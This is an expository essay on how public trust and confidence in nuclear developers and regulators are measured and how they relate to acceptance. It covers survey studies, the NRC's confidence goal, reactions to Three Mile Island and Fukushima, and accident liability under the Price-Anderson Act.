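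Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by asking about one specific action. In *Review of NUREG-0654, Supplement 3*, Jones, Walton and Sullivan (2008) used focus groups and a telephone survey to study what Americans knew about the protective measures for a nuclear emergency and how much confidence they had in them. The answers help planners estimate how many people would follow an instruction to leave or stay indoors, which is more useful to them than a general rating of the nuclear industry.

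Researchers can also observe how much people rely on someone. *Trust in advisors*, a plan for experiments between 2003 and 2006, proposed to give participants advice about various hazards and measure how much their own risk estimates depended on it. The plan called this "actual trust", as distinct from "stated trust", the rating a participant gives the adviser. A participant might give a government department a low rating but still move her estimate most of the way towards the department's figure.

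### Votes, objections and lawsuits

A referendum is a more serious test of acceptance than a poll because the result may decide whether a project goes ahead. But it measures only the answer to the question on the ballot. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation's members voted to begin a detailed assessment of the Canadian repository, so their yes vote did not mean they accepted the repository itself. A no vote also does not show whether the voter doubts the operator's competence, dislikes the extra lorries or thinks the payment is too small. A short exit poll could help separate these reasons.

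Researchers can also count formal objections, protests and lawsuits. These take time and money, so the people behind them probably care a good deal. But a rich neighbourhood can afford more lawsuits than a poor one that is just as worried, and people who think they will lose may not sue. A lack of objections is therefore weak evidence of acceptance.

Some complaints even suggest confidence in the regulator. As the NRC's *Analysis of Comments Received on the Draft Strategic Plan* explains, anyone may petition the NRC to suspend or revoke a licence, and an agency director must explain the decision in writing. A neighbour who files a petition may strongly oppose the plant, but she probably thinks the NRC might listen. If the number of petitions falls, the plants may have improved, or people may have given up on the regulator.

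### General trust and scepticism

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2003), in *Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation*, examined what people mean when they say they trust those who regulate risks. They asked separate samples about government and its policies on five risks, using statements about the government's competence, care, fairness and openness, among other qualities.

They then applied principal-component analysis, a statistical method that combines answers that tend to rise and fall together into a few scores, or dimensions. Competence, care, fairness and openness all belonged to a single dimension of general trust, so people who called the government competent also tended to call it caring. The other dimension was scepticism about how the government makes and carries out its policies on risk. The same two dimensions appeared in all five samples.

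The two scores were independent, so a person with high general trust could be either sceptical or unsceptical. Poortinga and Pidgeon combined them into a range of attitudes from full trust to deep distrust. Critical trust combines high general trust with high scepticism. Someone with this attitude might think the regulator is able and well-meaning but still want to know who lobbied it before its last decision. Poortinga and Pidgeon argued that "critical but involved citizens" may often suit a functioning society better than fully trusting ones. Critical trust is close to the civic vigilance that Lehtonen and his colleagues looked for in newspapers.

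The finding makes it hard to measure confidence separately from trust, because these respondents did not separate a regulator's ability from its motives. They may have known little about the regulators and answered every question from a general impression of the government, which would also explain why the results were so similar for five quite different risks. People may distinguish more finely when they have evidence about each quality, and Twyman and colleagues treated competence and motives as separate influences on whether people follow advice. Without such evidence, survey questions about ten qualities of a regulator may all measure the same general impression.

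### Six technologies and eight conditions

Rogers (1998), in *Siting potentially hazardous facilities*, asked whether Americans' acceptance of a facility depended more on the technology or on the conditions that came with it. He used a national telephone survey from February to April 1992. It covered three ways of generating electricity (nuclear, coal and wind) and three kinds of hazardous waste facility (an incinerator, a store and a transport depot). For each one, interviewers asked how strongly people favoured or opposed eight things:

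- having the facility in the area;
- offering companies tax incentives to build there;
- requiring continuous monitoring;
- requiring emergency plans;
- requiring community advisory boards to keep the public informed;
- asking the company to pay for benefits such as scholarships and better roads;
- giving nearby residents lower taxes or utility rates;
- giving nearby residents the authority to change operations to improve safety.

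Only wind farms had majority support when people considered just having the facility in their area. Just under half favoured a coal plant, and fewer than a quarter favoured a waste store or an incinerator. But support for emergency plans, advisory boards and monitoring was generally above 90%. About 72% favoured giving residents authority over safety, 70% the community benefits, and roughly 60% lower taxes or rates for neighbours.

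Rogers found that the answers varied much more between conditions than between technologies. For the same technology, 58.3% of the differences between conditions were statistically significant, compared with 11.9% of the differences between technologies under the same condition. He concluded that people accept a risk largely because of the conditions attached to it, just as a skydiver accepts the risk of a jump provided she has a parachute.

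Rogers's numbers do not fully support this conclusion, because the questions measured different things. A woman who opposes an incinerator can still want it to have an emergency plan if someone builds it anyway. Her answer would count in favour of the plan, even though she has not accepted the incinerator. To find out whether the plan changed her mind, the interviewer would have had to ask whether she would favour an incinerator that had one. Rogers recognised that people might be judging either the technology or the condition, and he also asked which measures would reduce risk or raise costs. Those answers help explain why people liked emergency plans, but they do not show how many would accept a facility that had one.

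The sample size is also unclear. Rogers reports 305 to 429 people in the text, depending on the question, but 602 to 665 in a footnote. Either would be large enough to show the gap between 25% and 95%, though some of the smaller differences are less certain.

The survey is good evidence of what people want from those who run hazardous facilities. Respondents gave most support to monitoring, emergency planning and information, and less to payments. A company or regulator can provide the first three to give people grounds for confidence, although people can want inspections without having confidence in the inspectors.

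### Trust without a choice

The sociologist Brian Wynne has objected that people may say they trust an institution because they depend on it. In *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* (2006), he described the public's "reluctant acquiescence" in its growing dependence on experts. He called the result "as-if trust", in which people behave as if they trusted the experts but remain ambivalent.

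The clearest example comes from West Cumbria, a region of north-west England that depends heavily on the nuclear industry. In *Risk and Trust*, Szerszynski (1999) quotes a focus group participant from research there by Wynne and two colleagues. The participant said of the industry and the government, "we have to believe them". The researchers thought that residents needed this sort of trust to live satisfactorily in the area but did not really feel it. If a pollster had asked the same participant whether he trusted the industry, he might have said yes.

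Wynne found similar ambivalence among Cumbrian sheep farmers whose livelihoods had suffered from radioactive caesium. In *Social identities and public uptake of science*, he connected this ambivalence to the farmers' multiple social networks and identities. For example, a farmer might be angry with officials about his sheep but have a brother who works at the nuclear plant. The farmer's answer to a question about trust could then depend on which relationship he had in mind.

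Szerszynski added that an expression of trust can also be a demand. Someone who tells a plant manager "We trust you to keep our children safe" may be trying to make him feel responsible, in which case a researcher who records her words as a favourable judgement has misunderstood her. Such demands are more likely at a public meeting with the manager than in an anonymous survey, where he will never hear what she said.

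The objection makes a high score harder to interpret, especially in a town with one large employer. But a few interviews cannot show how common as-if trust is, and some people who depend on a plant may also have good reasons to trust it. Researchers can partly separate these groups by asking whether people feel able to criticise the plant, whether they would move away if they could afford to, and what evidence supports their trust. Someone who mentions a recent inspection has probably thought about the plant's performance, while someone who says there is no other work in the area may only be resigned to the plant.

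Wynne also criticised officials for asking the public only the questions that interested officials. Nuclear experts often defined the issue as the risk of death from a plant's routine releases. People who opposed nuclear power might instead worry about uranium mining, weapons or waste that would last for thousands of years. A survey limited to the experts' question would make these people look ignorant when they were answering a different one. An open question such as "What, if anything, worries you about this plant?" makes this mistake less likely, though the answers take longer to analyse.

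### The NRC's confidence goal

The NRC had practical trouble measuring public confidence after making it a goal for 2000 to 2005. Its *Strategic Plan* said the agency wanted many groups, including the general public, Congress, reactor owners and Indian tribes, to increasingly recognise that its work kept them adequately protected. The goal was about people's beliefs, so the obvious way to check progress was to ask them.

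The staff recommended a public confidence survey, but the Commission rejected it on 27 March 2000. The agency's secretary recorded the decision in *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2000). The commissioners preferred to collect more feedback from people who came to public meetings. They told the staff to pay for this from existing resources and to concentrate on responding better to the feedback they already received. They did not rule out a future survey.

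In *Commissioner McGaffigan's Comments on COMSECYs-99-036, -038, and -042*, McGaffigan said he had been critical of efforts to design a "public confidence meter", though he thought the NRC should have some awareness of the public's confidence. Another comment on the draft plan raised the questions of whom to survey, how to allow for outside events, and how to compare the results with the goal. For example, an accident in another country could lower confidence in the NRC in a year when its inspectors did excellent work.

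According to its analysis of the comments, the NRC decided to use feedback forms from selected meetings and other contacts as a "proxy" for public confidence. It also adopted measures of its own activity. It would count itself successful if it:

- met its milestones for collecting and analysing information about confidence;
- held the public outreach events it had scheduled;
- met its milestones for assessing how well it handled reports of safety problems;
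- decided petitions for enforcement action within 120 days.

All of these were worth doing, but the NRC could have done every one while public confidence fell. The feedback forms came closest to measuring what people thought, but they reached only those who dealt with the agency. A resident who had lost all faith in the NRC would probably not attend its meetings. By contrast, the NRC measured its safety goal by outcomes such as deaths, illnesses and sabotage, and a single occurrence would trigger a review of its work.

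The NRC also planned to survey people who reported safety problems. In June, Travers (2000), in *Status of Staff Initiative to Survey Allegers*, told the commissioners that comments from the White House budget office had significantly changed the schedule and the resources needed. The NRC (2000) announced a one-year pilot that October. Each person would receive a one-page questionnaire about how the staff had treated them and how promptly the agency had responded. This was a sensible way to assess how the NRC handled such reports, because the respondents had dealt with it directly. But their answers could not represent the many Americans who had never contacted the agency.

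*Comments of Commissioner Merrifield concerning COMSECY-99-036* criticized many of the draft measures as "nebulously written", including all those about public confidence. Merrifield could imagine the NRC "making the same nebulous statements five years from now". The staff revised the measures in response, mostly to refer to milestones that the NRC would choose each year. This made success easier to check but did not bring the measures much closer to measuring public confidence.

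NC WARN (2003), a campaign group in North Carolina, published a letter in which critics of the NRC explained their votes of "no confidence" in the agency. They said the commissioners had held more closed meetings in three years than in the previous fifteen. They also cited surveys in which nearly half of the agency's workers were reluctant to raise safety concerns. The NRC had recently given the public more chances to ask questions at meetings, but the critics said its staff could not give meaningful answers. If they were right, the agency had increased its outreach without doing much to earn their confidence.

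The NRC could have commissioned a small annual national survey, with extra respondents near reactors, and asked the same few questions each year. It could not have attributed every rise or fall to its own work, but it would have known whether confidence was moving towards the goal.

### Evidence from outside surveys

To find out whether public confidence is warranted, researchers need evidence about the developer and the regulator from sources other than public opinion. Each component of confidence requires different evidence.

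| Component | Evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Incident records, peer reviews and repeated faults | A company may report few incidents because it does not look for them |
| Financial responsibility | Money available for victims, compared with a plausible loss | The company may choose a low estimate of the loss |
| Regulatory vigilance | Inspections, faults found, sanctions and time taken to repair faults | A regulator may impose few penalties because it is timid |

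Minor incidents usually show more about competence than major accidents, which are too rare to reveal much about one plant. NEI (2001), the American nuclear industry's trade association, explained in a manual for plant operators that the NRC's new oversight system relied mainly on performance indicators and inspection findings. Companies collect and report the indicator data themselves, so inspectors need to check their accuracy. Peer reviewers can add an expert judgement of how managers respond to problems.

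A developer is not always solely responsible for its good record. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits two decades of improvement partly to a strong, independent NRC and to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body. As a trade association, NEI has an interest in presenting the industry favourably, but it has less reason to credit the regulator for the companies' success. If it is right, a plant with an excellent record might do worse under weaker supervision.

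The test of financial responsibility is simpler. If a company can draw on $1 billion in assets and insurance, and a serious but plausible accident would cost $10 billion, the company could pay for only a tenth of the harm. An independent body should estimate the loss, because the company can make its cover look more adequate by assuming a smaller accident.

Who found the faults that eventually came to light is a better test of a regulator's vigilance than the number of inspections and fines. The regulator is probably alert if its inspectors found most of the faults and the company repaired them promptly, but probably not if workers, journalists or outside laboratories found most of them. Outside audits are also useful. For example, *Nuclear Regulation* (2000), by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, reports a survey of the NRC's staff that included their views on the quality of the agency's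 work and its management. These are opinions too, but the employees, unlike most of the public, have seen the work from the inside.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, 40% have confidence in a developer's competence, 30% in its ability to pay for a serious accident and 35% in the regulator. The sponsor averages these figures, (40 + 30 + 35) / 3 = 35%, and announces that "35% of the public has confidence".

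But the percentage of people who have confidence in all three could be anything from 0% to 30%. It cannot be higher than 30% because only 300 people think the company could pay. It would be 30% if all 300 also had confidence in the company's competence and in the regulator. It would be 0% if none of them were among the 400 who think the company competent.

If the answers overlap as much as possible, 300 people have confidence in all three and 600 have confidence in none. If they overlap as little as possible, everybody has confidence in at least one, but nobody has confidence in all three. Poortinga and Pidgeon's results suggest that the answers would overlap quite a lot, because people who rate an institution well on one quality tend to rate it well on others. But their respondents were judging only the government, so the sponsor should not assume the same overlap when a survey also asks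 about a company. The sponsor already has each person's answers and can instead count how many people have confidence in all three.

The next step is to compare these answers with the independent evidence. Say peer reviewers rate the developer highly and its incident record supports their rating. The 400 people with confidence in its competence are then right, and the other 600 are too doubtful. The company has only $1 billion to cover a plausible loss of $10 billion, so the 300 people who think it could pay are wrong. The regulator finds most faults before anyone else does, but it has never had to sanction a powerful company, so nobody can yet say whether the 350 people with confidence in the regulator are right.

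Suppose the company runs an advertising campaign about its financial strength but buys no more insurance. A year later, 60% of people think it could pay for a serious accident, and the other two answers are unchanged. The average has risen from 35% to 45%, but the campaign has only misled another 300 people. If the company had bought enough insurance to cover the whole $10 billion, the same rise would have been an improvement.

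### When a higher score is bad news

A score can also rise because people have less information. If a regulator stops reporting minor incidents publicly, residents may become more confident because they hear about fewer problems. Tuler and Kasperson point out that openness can increase trust but can also reveal problems that make an institution look less competent. They add that very high trust may tempt managers to make decisions in private, with little public participation. High confidence may therefore weaken the scrutiny that helped keep the plant safe.

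Average confidence in a town will also rise if residents who distrust a plant move away, even though nobody has changed their mind. Others who distrust it may stay but stop complaining because they no longer expect an answer. Interviewing the same people each year would help researchers detect the departures, and asking for their reasons would help identify those who have given up.

In a speech in August 2000, Merrifield said that recent polls showed confidence in the safety of nuclear power rising again. He thought this would not have happened without the industry's improvements in safety performance over the previous few years. Better safety performance may have raised confidence, but the fact that both rose together is weak evidence that it did. He also mentioned growing concern about pollution from fossil fuels, which could have made people more favourable to nuclear power whatever its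 safety record.

A comparison between plants would be more informative. Researchers could survey the neighbours of 20 reactors and check whether confidence was higher near plants with better inspection results. If it wasn't, people would probably be responding to something else, such as local jobs or advertising. They might also have no way of knowing which plants were better, since the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations keeps its ratings confidential. In that case, the first thing to improve would be the information residents receive, even if doing so lowered confidence in the worst plants.

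## Whether confidence leads to acceptance

If confidence in developers and regulators reliably led people to accept a technology, officials could pursue either goal and expect to reach both. Surveys often find that people who trust the institutions in charge are readier to accept a technology, but the surveys rarely show why. Most surveys also use "trust" broadly, to mean a mixture of shared values and confidence in performance.

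### Two models of trust and acceptance

Researchers usually explain the link with one of two models, which differ in where the influence starts:

- Causal chain: trust in the institutions → perceived risk and perceived benefit → acceptance.
- Associationist model: general attitude to the technology → trust, perceived risk, perceived benefit and acceptance, all at once.

Suppose a pollster asks a shopper about genetically modified (GM) maize. On the causal-chain model, the shopper trusts the food regulator, concludes that the maize is probably safe and useful, and is therefore willing to eat it. On the associationist model, she already likes or dislikes the idea of GM food and answers every question accordingly. If she dislikes it, she will call the maize dangerous and pointless and say that the regulator is too close to the industry.

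The models have different implications for officials. If the causal chain is right, improving the regulator should raise acceptance once people notice the improvement, but if the associationist model is right, it will change few minds about GM maize. A popular new product could even raise the regulator's ratings when the regulator's work had not changed, and those ratings would then be poor evidence that confidence was warranted.

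### Evidence for the causal chain

In *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits*, Siegrist (2000) tested the causal chain for gene technology in a sample of 1,001 Swiss citizens aged 18 to 74. He used structural equation modelling, which estimates the strength of each proposed causal link and checks how well the whole model reproduces the correlations in the data. In his model, trust in the institutions that used gene technology affected acceptance only indirectly, by raising perceived benefit and lowering perceived risk. The model fitted the data very well for both women and men.

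The size of an indirect effect is the product of the effects at each step along its path. Suppose a one-point rise in trust raises perceived benefit by 0.5 points and lowers perceived risk by 0.4. Suppose also each point of perceived benefit adds 0.6 to acceptance and each point of perceived risk subtracts 0.3. The total effect of trust on acceptance is (0.5 × 0.6) + (−0.4 × −0.3) = 0.42. In this invented example, 0.30 of the 0.42 comes through perceived benefit, so an official who saw trust only as a way to calm fears would miss most of its effect.

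Siegrist's comparison of women and men suggests that greater trust does not always lead to greater acceptance. The women in his sample trusted the institutions more than the men did, yet they saw less benefit in gene technology and accepted it less. The two groups did not differ significantly in the risk they perceived. Something other than trust must have lowered the women's view of the benefits enough to outweigh their greater trust.

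A good fit also doesn't establish the direction of causation. In a simpler chain, trust affects perceived risk and perceived risk affects acceptance. If the correlations for those two steps are −0.5 and −0.6, the chain predicts a correlation of 0.30 between trust and acceptance. The prediction is the same if both effects run the other way, so that people who accept a technology come to see less risk in it and therefore trust its managers more. If a survey questions people only once, fit alone can't show which of these two chains is correct.

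### Evidence for a general attitude

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, compared the two models directly, using three sets of data on British attitudes to GM food. Many people consult affect, a quick feeling that something is good or bad, before they weigh up any details. In these data, affect accounted for much of what perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust in regulation and acceptability had in common. They concluded that trust expressed how acceptable people found GM food and did not determine it.

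This is serious evidence against the causal chain. However, the feeling that GM food is good is nearly the same attitude as the opinion that it is acceptable, so a strong link between them is unsurprising. GM food was also a familiar controversy in Britain by then, and many people probably had firmer opinions about the food than about the officials who regulated it. The associationist model may work less well for a technology people have only just heard of.

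*Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (2003) similarly found that people's attitudes to GM food affected how much they trusted the source of information about it, but their trust in the source did not seem to affect how they reacted to the information. For example, an opponent of GM food may decide that the author of a reassuring leaflet has a commercial motive. However, trusting a leaflet's author differs from having confidence in an inspector, whose decisions can make the food safer whether or not anyone believes her.

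Boecker and Nocella, in *A critical account of the relationship between institutional trust, risk perception*, added a conceptual objection to the causal chain. They argued that trust matters to a decision only if the person already sees some risk, so perceived risk cannot simply be a result of trust. They also reported consumer surveys from Italy and Germany that supported the associationist model. Their objection shows that some awareness of danger has to come before trust, but trust could still affect how large the danger seems. An airline passenger knows that aircraft can crash, but she may think a crash less likely because she has confidence in the people who inspect them.

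### How much trust explains

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that trust is only modestly related to perceived risk. People can think that experts are honest and competent and still believe that science has not discovered all the dangers. A resident who admires the engineers at a waste store may still worry about what will happen to it in 5,000 years, because she doubts anyone can know.

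A correlation of 0.3 between trust and perceived risk means that differences in trust statistically account for only 9% (0.3 × 0.3) of the differences in perceived risk. In 1996 surveys of about 5,400 people in Sweden, Spain, Britain and France, trust predicted perceived risk in every country, but the relationship was weak in Spain and France and moderate in Britain and Sweden. It was stronger for nuclear risks than for others, which suggests that results for one technology may not apply to another.

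Sjöberg's work on gene technology also raises a difficulty for the associationist model. Emotion explained very little of people's views in those data, less than beliefs about whether the technology interfered with nature, about its moral value and about science in general. A general attitude may therefore consist partly of moral convictions, which better inspection or more positive advertising would not easily change.

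Zhang and Dafoe found in 2018 that trust in institutions did not predict support for developing AI, which is another reason to doubt the causal chain. On their support scale of −2 to 2, the coefficients for trust in companies, international bodies and the American government ranged only from −0.03 to 0.02, and none was statistically significant. They had not planned this analysis before collecting the data, and they called it exploratory.

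The result may also be narrower than it looks. The regression used universities, non-profits and similar bodies as a reference group, and the published tables give no coefficient for trust in that group. If the other coefficients are measured relative to that group, they show only that trust in companies or governments predicted support no better than trust in the reference group did. They could then all be close to zero even if people who trusted every institution were more favourable to AI.

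### When people rely on the authorities

Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, proposed that trust in the authorities shapes perceived risk and benefit only when people know little about a hazard themselves. Most people can judge the danger of cycling on their own, for example, but have to rely on regulators to judge a pesticide. When 91 students assessed a range of hazards, the results supported this idea. It became influential, partly because it explained why some studies found a strong effect of trust and others almost none.

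A much larger repetition of the study contradicted the original finding about knowledge. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) questioned 1,070 people about 33 hazards, including the 25 in the original study. Each participant rated how risky and how beneficial each hazard was for the country, how much they knew about it, and how much confidence they had in the authorities regulating it. The researchers had published their method and the plan for their main analysis in advance.

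The participants were mostly German and Dutch students and American online workers, with an average age of 27, so they did not represent the population of any country. But the original participants were students too, so the new sample is hardly a worse test of the same claim. Earlier studies that looked for the effect in other ways had mixed results. For example, it appeared in studies of support for policies on student loans and pollution, but not in three studies of Covid-19, meat and climate change.

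Pauer and colleagues suggested that control matters more than knowledge. People who feel they have too little control over a danger depend on someone powerful to manage it, so their view of the danger may depend more on their confidence in that person. If so, confidence should matter a good deal to a family living beside a nuclear plant, who can't inspect the reactor or easily move away. But the researchers had not specified this analysis in advance, and it concerns perceived risk rather than acceptance. The family could think the plant fairly safe and still object that nobody consulted them.

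### Values and performance

The model of trust and confidence proposed by Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher implies that information about an institution's values should matter more than information about its performance, because people interpret its performance according to what they think its motives are. The evidence for this is thin. Pauer and colleagues report that later work by Earle and Siegrist gave judgements of morality a larger role than judgements of competence when people lacked knowledge. The statistical differences were marginal, however, because people who think an authority means well usually think it is competent too. Twyman and colleagues' experiment did not support the idea.

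In a British survey, Lam, Li and colleagues (2018, *Trust in Government and Effective Nuclear Safety Governance in Great Britain*) asked about seven qualities of the government: integrity, reliability, openness, fairness, competence, credibility and caring. Answers about competence and care were so closely related that they belonged to a single dimension, as in Poortinga and Pidgeon's earlier work on five risks. Integrity had the largest weight in that dimension, at 0.180, and competence had 0.130, compared with 0.143 for each quality if all seven had been weighted equally.

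Lam and her co-authors advised the government to concentrate on integrity, reliability and openness because these had the largest weights. This advice goes beyond the evidence. A large weight for integrity means only that answers about it were a good guide to a respondent's other answers. To find out whether more honest behaviour would raise trust more than better emergency planning would, researchers would have to observe what happened after the government changed one or the other.

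### Trust in the British government on nuclear safety

The same survey, which YouGov ran online for the Cambridge researchers in April 2015, covered 1,007 members of the public. When asked to judge the government by its record on public health, food, water and roads, 24% agreed that it was trustworthy on nuclear safety and emergencies, 42% disagreed, and the rest did neither. Only 28% trusted it to plan effectively for a nuclear catastrophe, while 52% did not.

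Earlier researchers in Hong Kong and Switzerland had treated trust as a possible cause of perceived risk, but Lam and colleagues used perceived risk to predict trust. In their survey, people who saw more risk in new nuclear technology were less likely to call the government trustworthy. Their equation implies that each one-point rise in perceived risk cuts the odds of calling the government trustworthy by about 23%, although their text gives 33%. Using the 23% figure, a one-point rise would reduce a 24% chance of that answer to about 20%.

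Voting intention had a far larger effect. The odds of a favourable answer were about eight times as high for people who intended to vote Conservative as for Labour supporters, which would raise the same 24% chance to about 72%. The Conservatives were leading the government at the time, so much of the apparent confidence in nuclear safety may have been approval of the party in power. If so, a change of government could alter both groups' answers even if the reactors and their inspectors stayed the same.

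Knowledge of nuclear technology and safety did not significantly predict trust, which is a reason to doubt that leaflets about reactors would raise it. People who felt more involved in the government's planning trusted the government more, though they may have felt involved because they already trusted it.

The researchers also concluded that replacing old reactors with new ones would not significantly reduce public fear, because their detailed measures of perceived risk differed little between the two. But when respondents were asked a simpler question about the risk of death or harm from radiation, 56% saw a high risk in old nuclear technology and 40% in new, which suggests that replacement could reduce fear.

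The survey therefore gives good evidence that perceived risk and trust in government are correlated in Britain. It does not show that more trust would produce more acceptance, because the researchers did not use trust or perceived risk to predict whether people wanted nuclear power.

### Losing trust faster than gaining it

Slovic claimed that trust is easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* describes a study in which 103 students judged how much each of 45 imaginary news events would change their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear plant. Bad news, such as officials covering up a safety problem, had a much larger effect than good news, such as a year without reported problems. The good news that increased trust most was the creation of a local advisory board with legal power to close the plant.

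This pattern could arise because accidents are more visible than safe days, newspapers report them more often, and people tend to find bad news more credible. The students may also have been reasoning well, because a serious accident is much stronger evidence of danger than a year without one is of safety.

Suppose a resident thinks her local plant is equally likely to have a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 100 chance of a serious accident each year. After one year without an accident, the probability that the lower figure is correct rises from 50% to only 50.2%. After a year with an accident, it falls to about 9%. If she relied only on the accident record, it would take about 254 more years without an accident to return to 50%. These changes follow from the rules of probability and involve no bias on her part.

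The calculation also supports O'Neill's point that an institution gives people a reason to believe it by making itself vulnerable to them. A company that knew its plant was unsafe would have good reason not to give its neighbours the power to close it. This may be why the students responded so well to the advisory board.

People's existing opinions may also affect how they take the news, a possibility Poortinga and Pidgeon examined in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs* (2004). An opponent of nuclear power may treat a cover-up as typical and a good inspection as a fluke, while a supporter does the opposite. The amount of trust an event destroys would then depend on who hears about it. Later writers have generally taken the research as support for the asymmetry, but Mathew White and Richard Eiser found in 2005 that the asymmetry was weaker when the news was vague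 or when people saw little danger to life or health.

Slovic's students were also predicting how they would react to hypothetical events. People may overestimate how long they would stay angry, or underestimate how quickly they would forget a small leak. Surveys before and after real accidents avoid this problem but have other limitations.

### After Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 quickly reduced support for nuclear power. Before the accident, about 60% of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants and about 30% opposed it, according to polls that Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap later collected. Immediately afterwards, each side had about 45%. Support recovered briefly after a few months and then fell again.

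These polls measured acceptance, and it is harder to say what happened to confidence. Many Americans had doubted the nuclear industry and its regulators before 1979. During the accident, the company's spokesmen gave reassurances they later had to withdraw. After one spokesman ruled out a meltdown, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said one was possible. Many residents who left the area said the conflicting information had worried them. They had good reason to lose confidence in the company even if their opinion of nuclear power in general stayed the same.

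The accident therefore gave people bad news about both the technology and its managers. It also came less than two weeks after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a company's attempt to hide it. National polls on support for new plants cannot separate these influences. A person might have turned against nuclear power because she thought the managers had lied, because she had just learned that a reactor could melt, or because the film had frightened her.

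The Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 is a better test, because people in other countries learned little from it about their own regulators. Lam and colleagues summarise a survey in 42 countries which found that acceptance of nuclear power fell sharply after the accident, especially in countries with a high density of reactors. They also cite research among residents near a Chinese nuclear plant, who saw the risk to themselves and to society as moderate before the accident and serious afterwards.

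After Fukushima, confidence in the German and Chinese regulators may have fallen along with acceptance, even though no inspector in either country had done anything wrong. People may have reasoned that if a rich country with long experience of reactors could fail, their own country could too. They would then have lost confidence in their own regulator without any new evidence about its performance.

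Vivianne Visschers and Michael Siegrist happened to survey people in Switzerland five months before the accident, and they questioned the same people again afterwards. Acceptance of nuclear power and trust had both fallen. Pauer and colleagues note that people's trust before the accident predicted how they responded to the risk later. This is better evidence for the causal chain than a single survey, because trust was measured before the response. It does not prove the chain, since people who liked nuclear power in 2010 were probably more trusting then and less alarmed the following year.

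Not every fall in trust after an accident needs a remedy. *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework* (Bearth and Siegrist, 2021) uses Fukushima as a case study to question the common assumption that the public simply has too little trust. O'Neill's argument for well-placed trust also implies that people have reason to trust regulators less if the accident revealed that they had neglected a danger.

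### What surveys cannot show

If confidence and acceptance are correlated, either could be causing the other. A third factor could also be causing both, and party loyalty is an obvious candidate in Britain. Imagine that Conservative voters trusted a Conservative government and liked nuclear power, while Labour voters did neither. The two attitudes would be correlated across the population even if neither affected the other. Researchers can ask about voting intention and allow for it, but not for causes they have not thought of.

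After two decades of this research, Siegrist (2021) concluded in *Trust and Risk Perception* that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and with the people asked, and that most studies are surveys that provide limited information about causes. He called for more experiments, although his own Swiss survey had done much to support the causal chain.

A fairly simple experiment could separate confidence from acceptance. Researchers would randomly assign 2,000 people to read one of two descriptions of the same proposed waste store. In one, the regulator can close the store without notice and publishes every inspection. In the other, it can only issue advice. Everyone would then answer separate questions about their confidence in the regulator and their support for the store. The two groups would be alike apart from chance differences, so a gap in their answers would be evidence that the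 regulator's powers had caused it.

Suppose the stronger regulator raised confidence from 35% to 50% and support for the store from 40% to 43%. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the change in support is a little over four percentage points, so the true effect could be zero or as much as seven points. The researchers could say that stronger powers increased confidence, but they would need a larger sample to tell whether those powers also increased support.

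Reading a paragraph about a regulator is also a poor substitute for living near a plant it inspects. A government planning stricter inspections could introduce them first at half the plants, chosen at random, and survey the neighbours of all the plants for several years. Few governments would want to delay a safety measure at the other half for the sake of research, but doing so would be easier if they had too few trained inspectors to start everywhere at once.

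## Financial responsibility: who pays after an accident

A plant can satisfy a strict inspector and still have an accident. Its neighbours would then need money for lost homes, wages and medical care, which is one reason confidence should rest on ability to pay as well as on competence and vigilance. The other reason is prevention, since a company that expects to pay for an accident has a financial motive to avoid one. A scheme can compensate victims without encouraging prevention, or encourage prevention without compensating victims. If a government promised to compensate every victim itself, for example, the neighbours could count on the money, but the company would have no added reason to be careful.

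### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a company has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected loss is 0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million. But the company has only $10 billion in assets and no insurance, so it expects to pay 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million. Victims or taxpayers bear the other $400 million of expected loss.

Such a company will turn down precautions that are well worth their cost. A better cooling system that costs $150 million and halves the chance of an accident would reduce the expected harm by $250 million but save the company only $50 million. A stronger containment building would leave the chance at 1% but limit the harm to $20 billion. That would reduce the expected harm by $300 million but save the company nothing, because even the smaller accident would take everything it owns.

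In a short essay on insurance and AI, Reddy writes that once a firm's possible liability exceeds what it can pay, further spending on safety does not lower its expected costs. This is true of a nuclear plant's containment building, which limits the damage from an accident, but not of its cooling system, which helps prevent one. The company still gains by preventing an accident in which it would lose its plant and go bankrupt. Judgment-proof companies therefore take some care, but less than they should.

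Compulsory insurance can correct this. If the law made the company insure the full $50 billion, the insurer would have to charge at least $500 million to break even. The better cooling system would then save the company $250 million, if the insurer noticed it and lowered the premium to match. An insurer that charged careful and careless companies the same premium would make matters worse, because the company would no longer risk even its own $10 billion. Economists call this moral hazard.

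### The American nuclear pool

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when the usual view was that companies would not build reactors without a limit on their liability. The Act makes plant owners responsible for harm to the public, requires them to arrange the money in advance, and caps what they owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives these figures for an accident at one large reactor:

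| Source of money | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | one policy | $500 million |
| Payments shared among reactor owners | 95 reactors × $158 million | about $15 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% on the shared payments | 95 reactors × $7.9 million | about $0.75 billion |
| Total, and the cap on liability | | about $16.3 billion |

Each owner buys the site policy from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, which describes the $500 million as a lifetime limit. An early accident would therefore leave less for a later one at the same site. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025.

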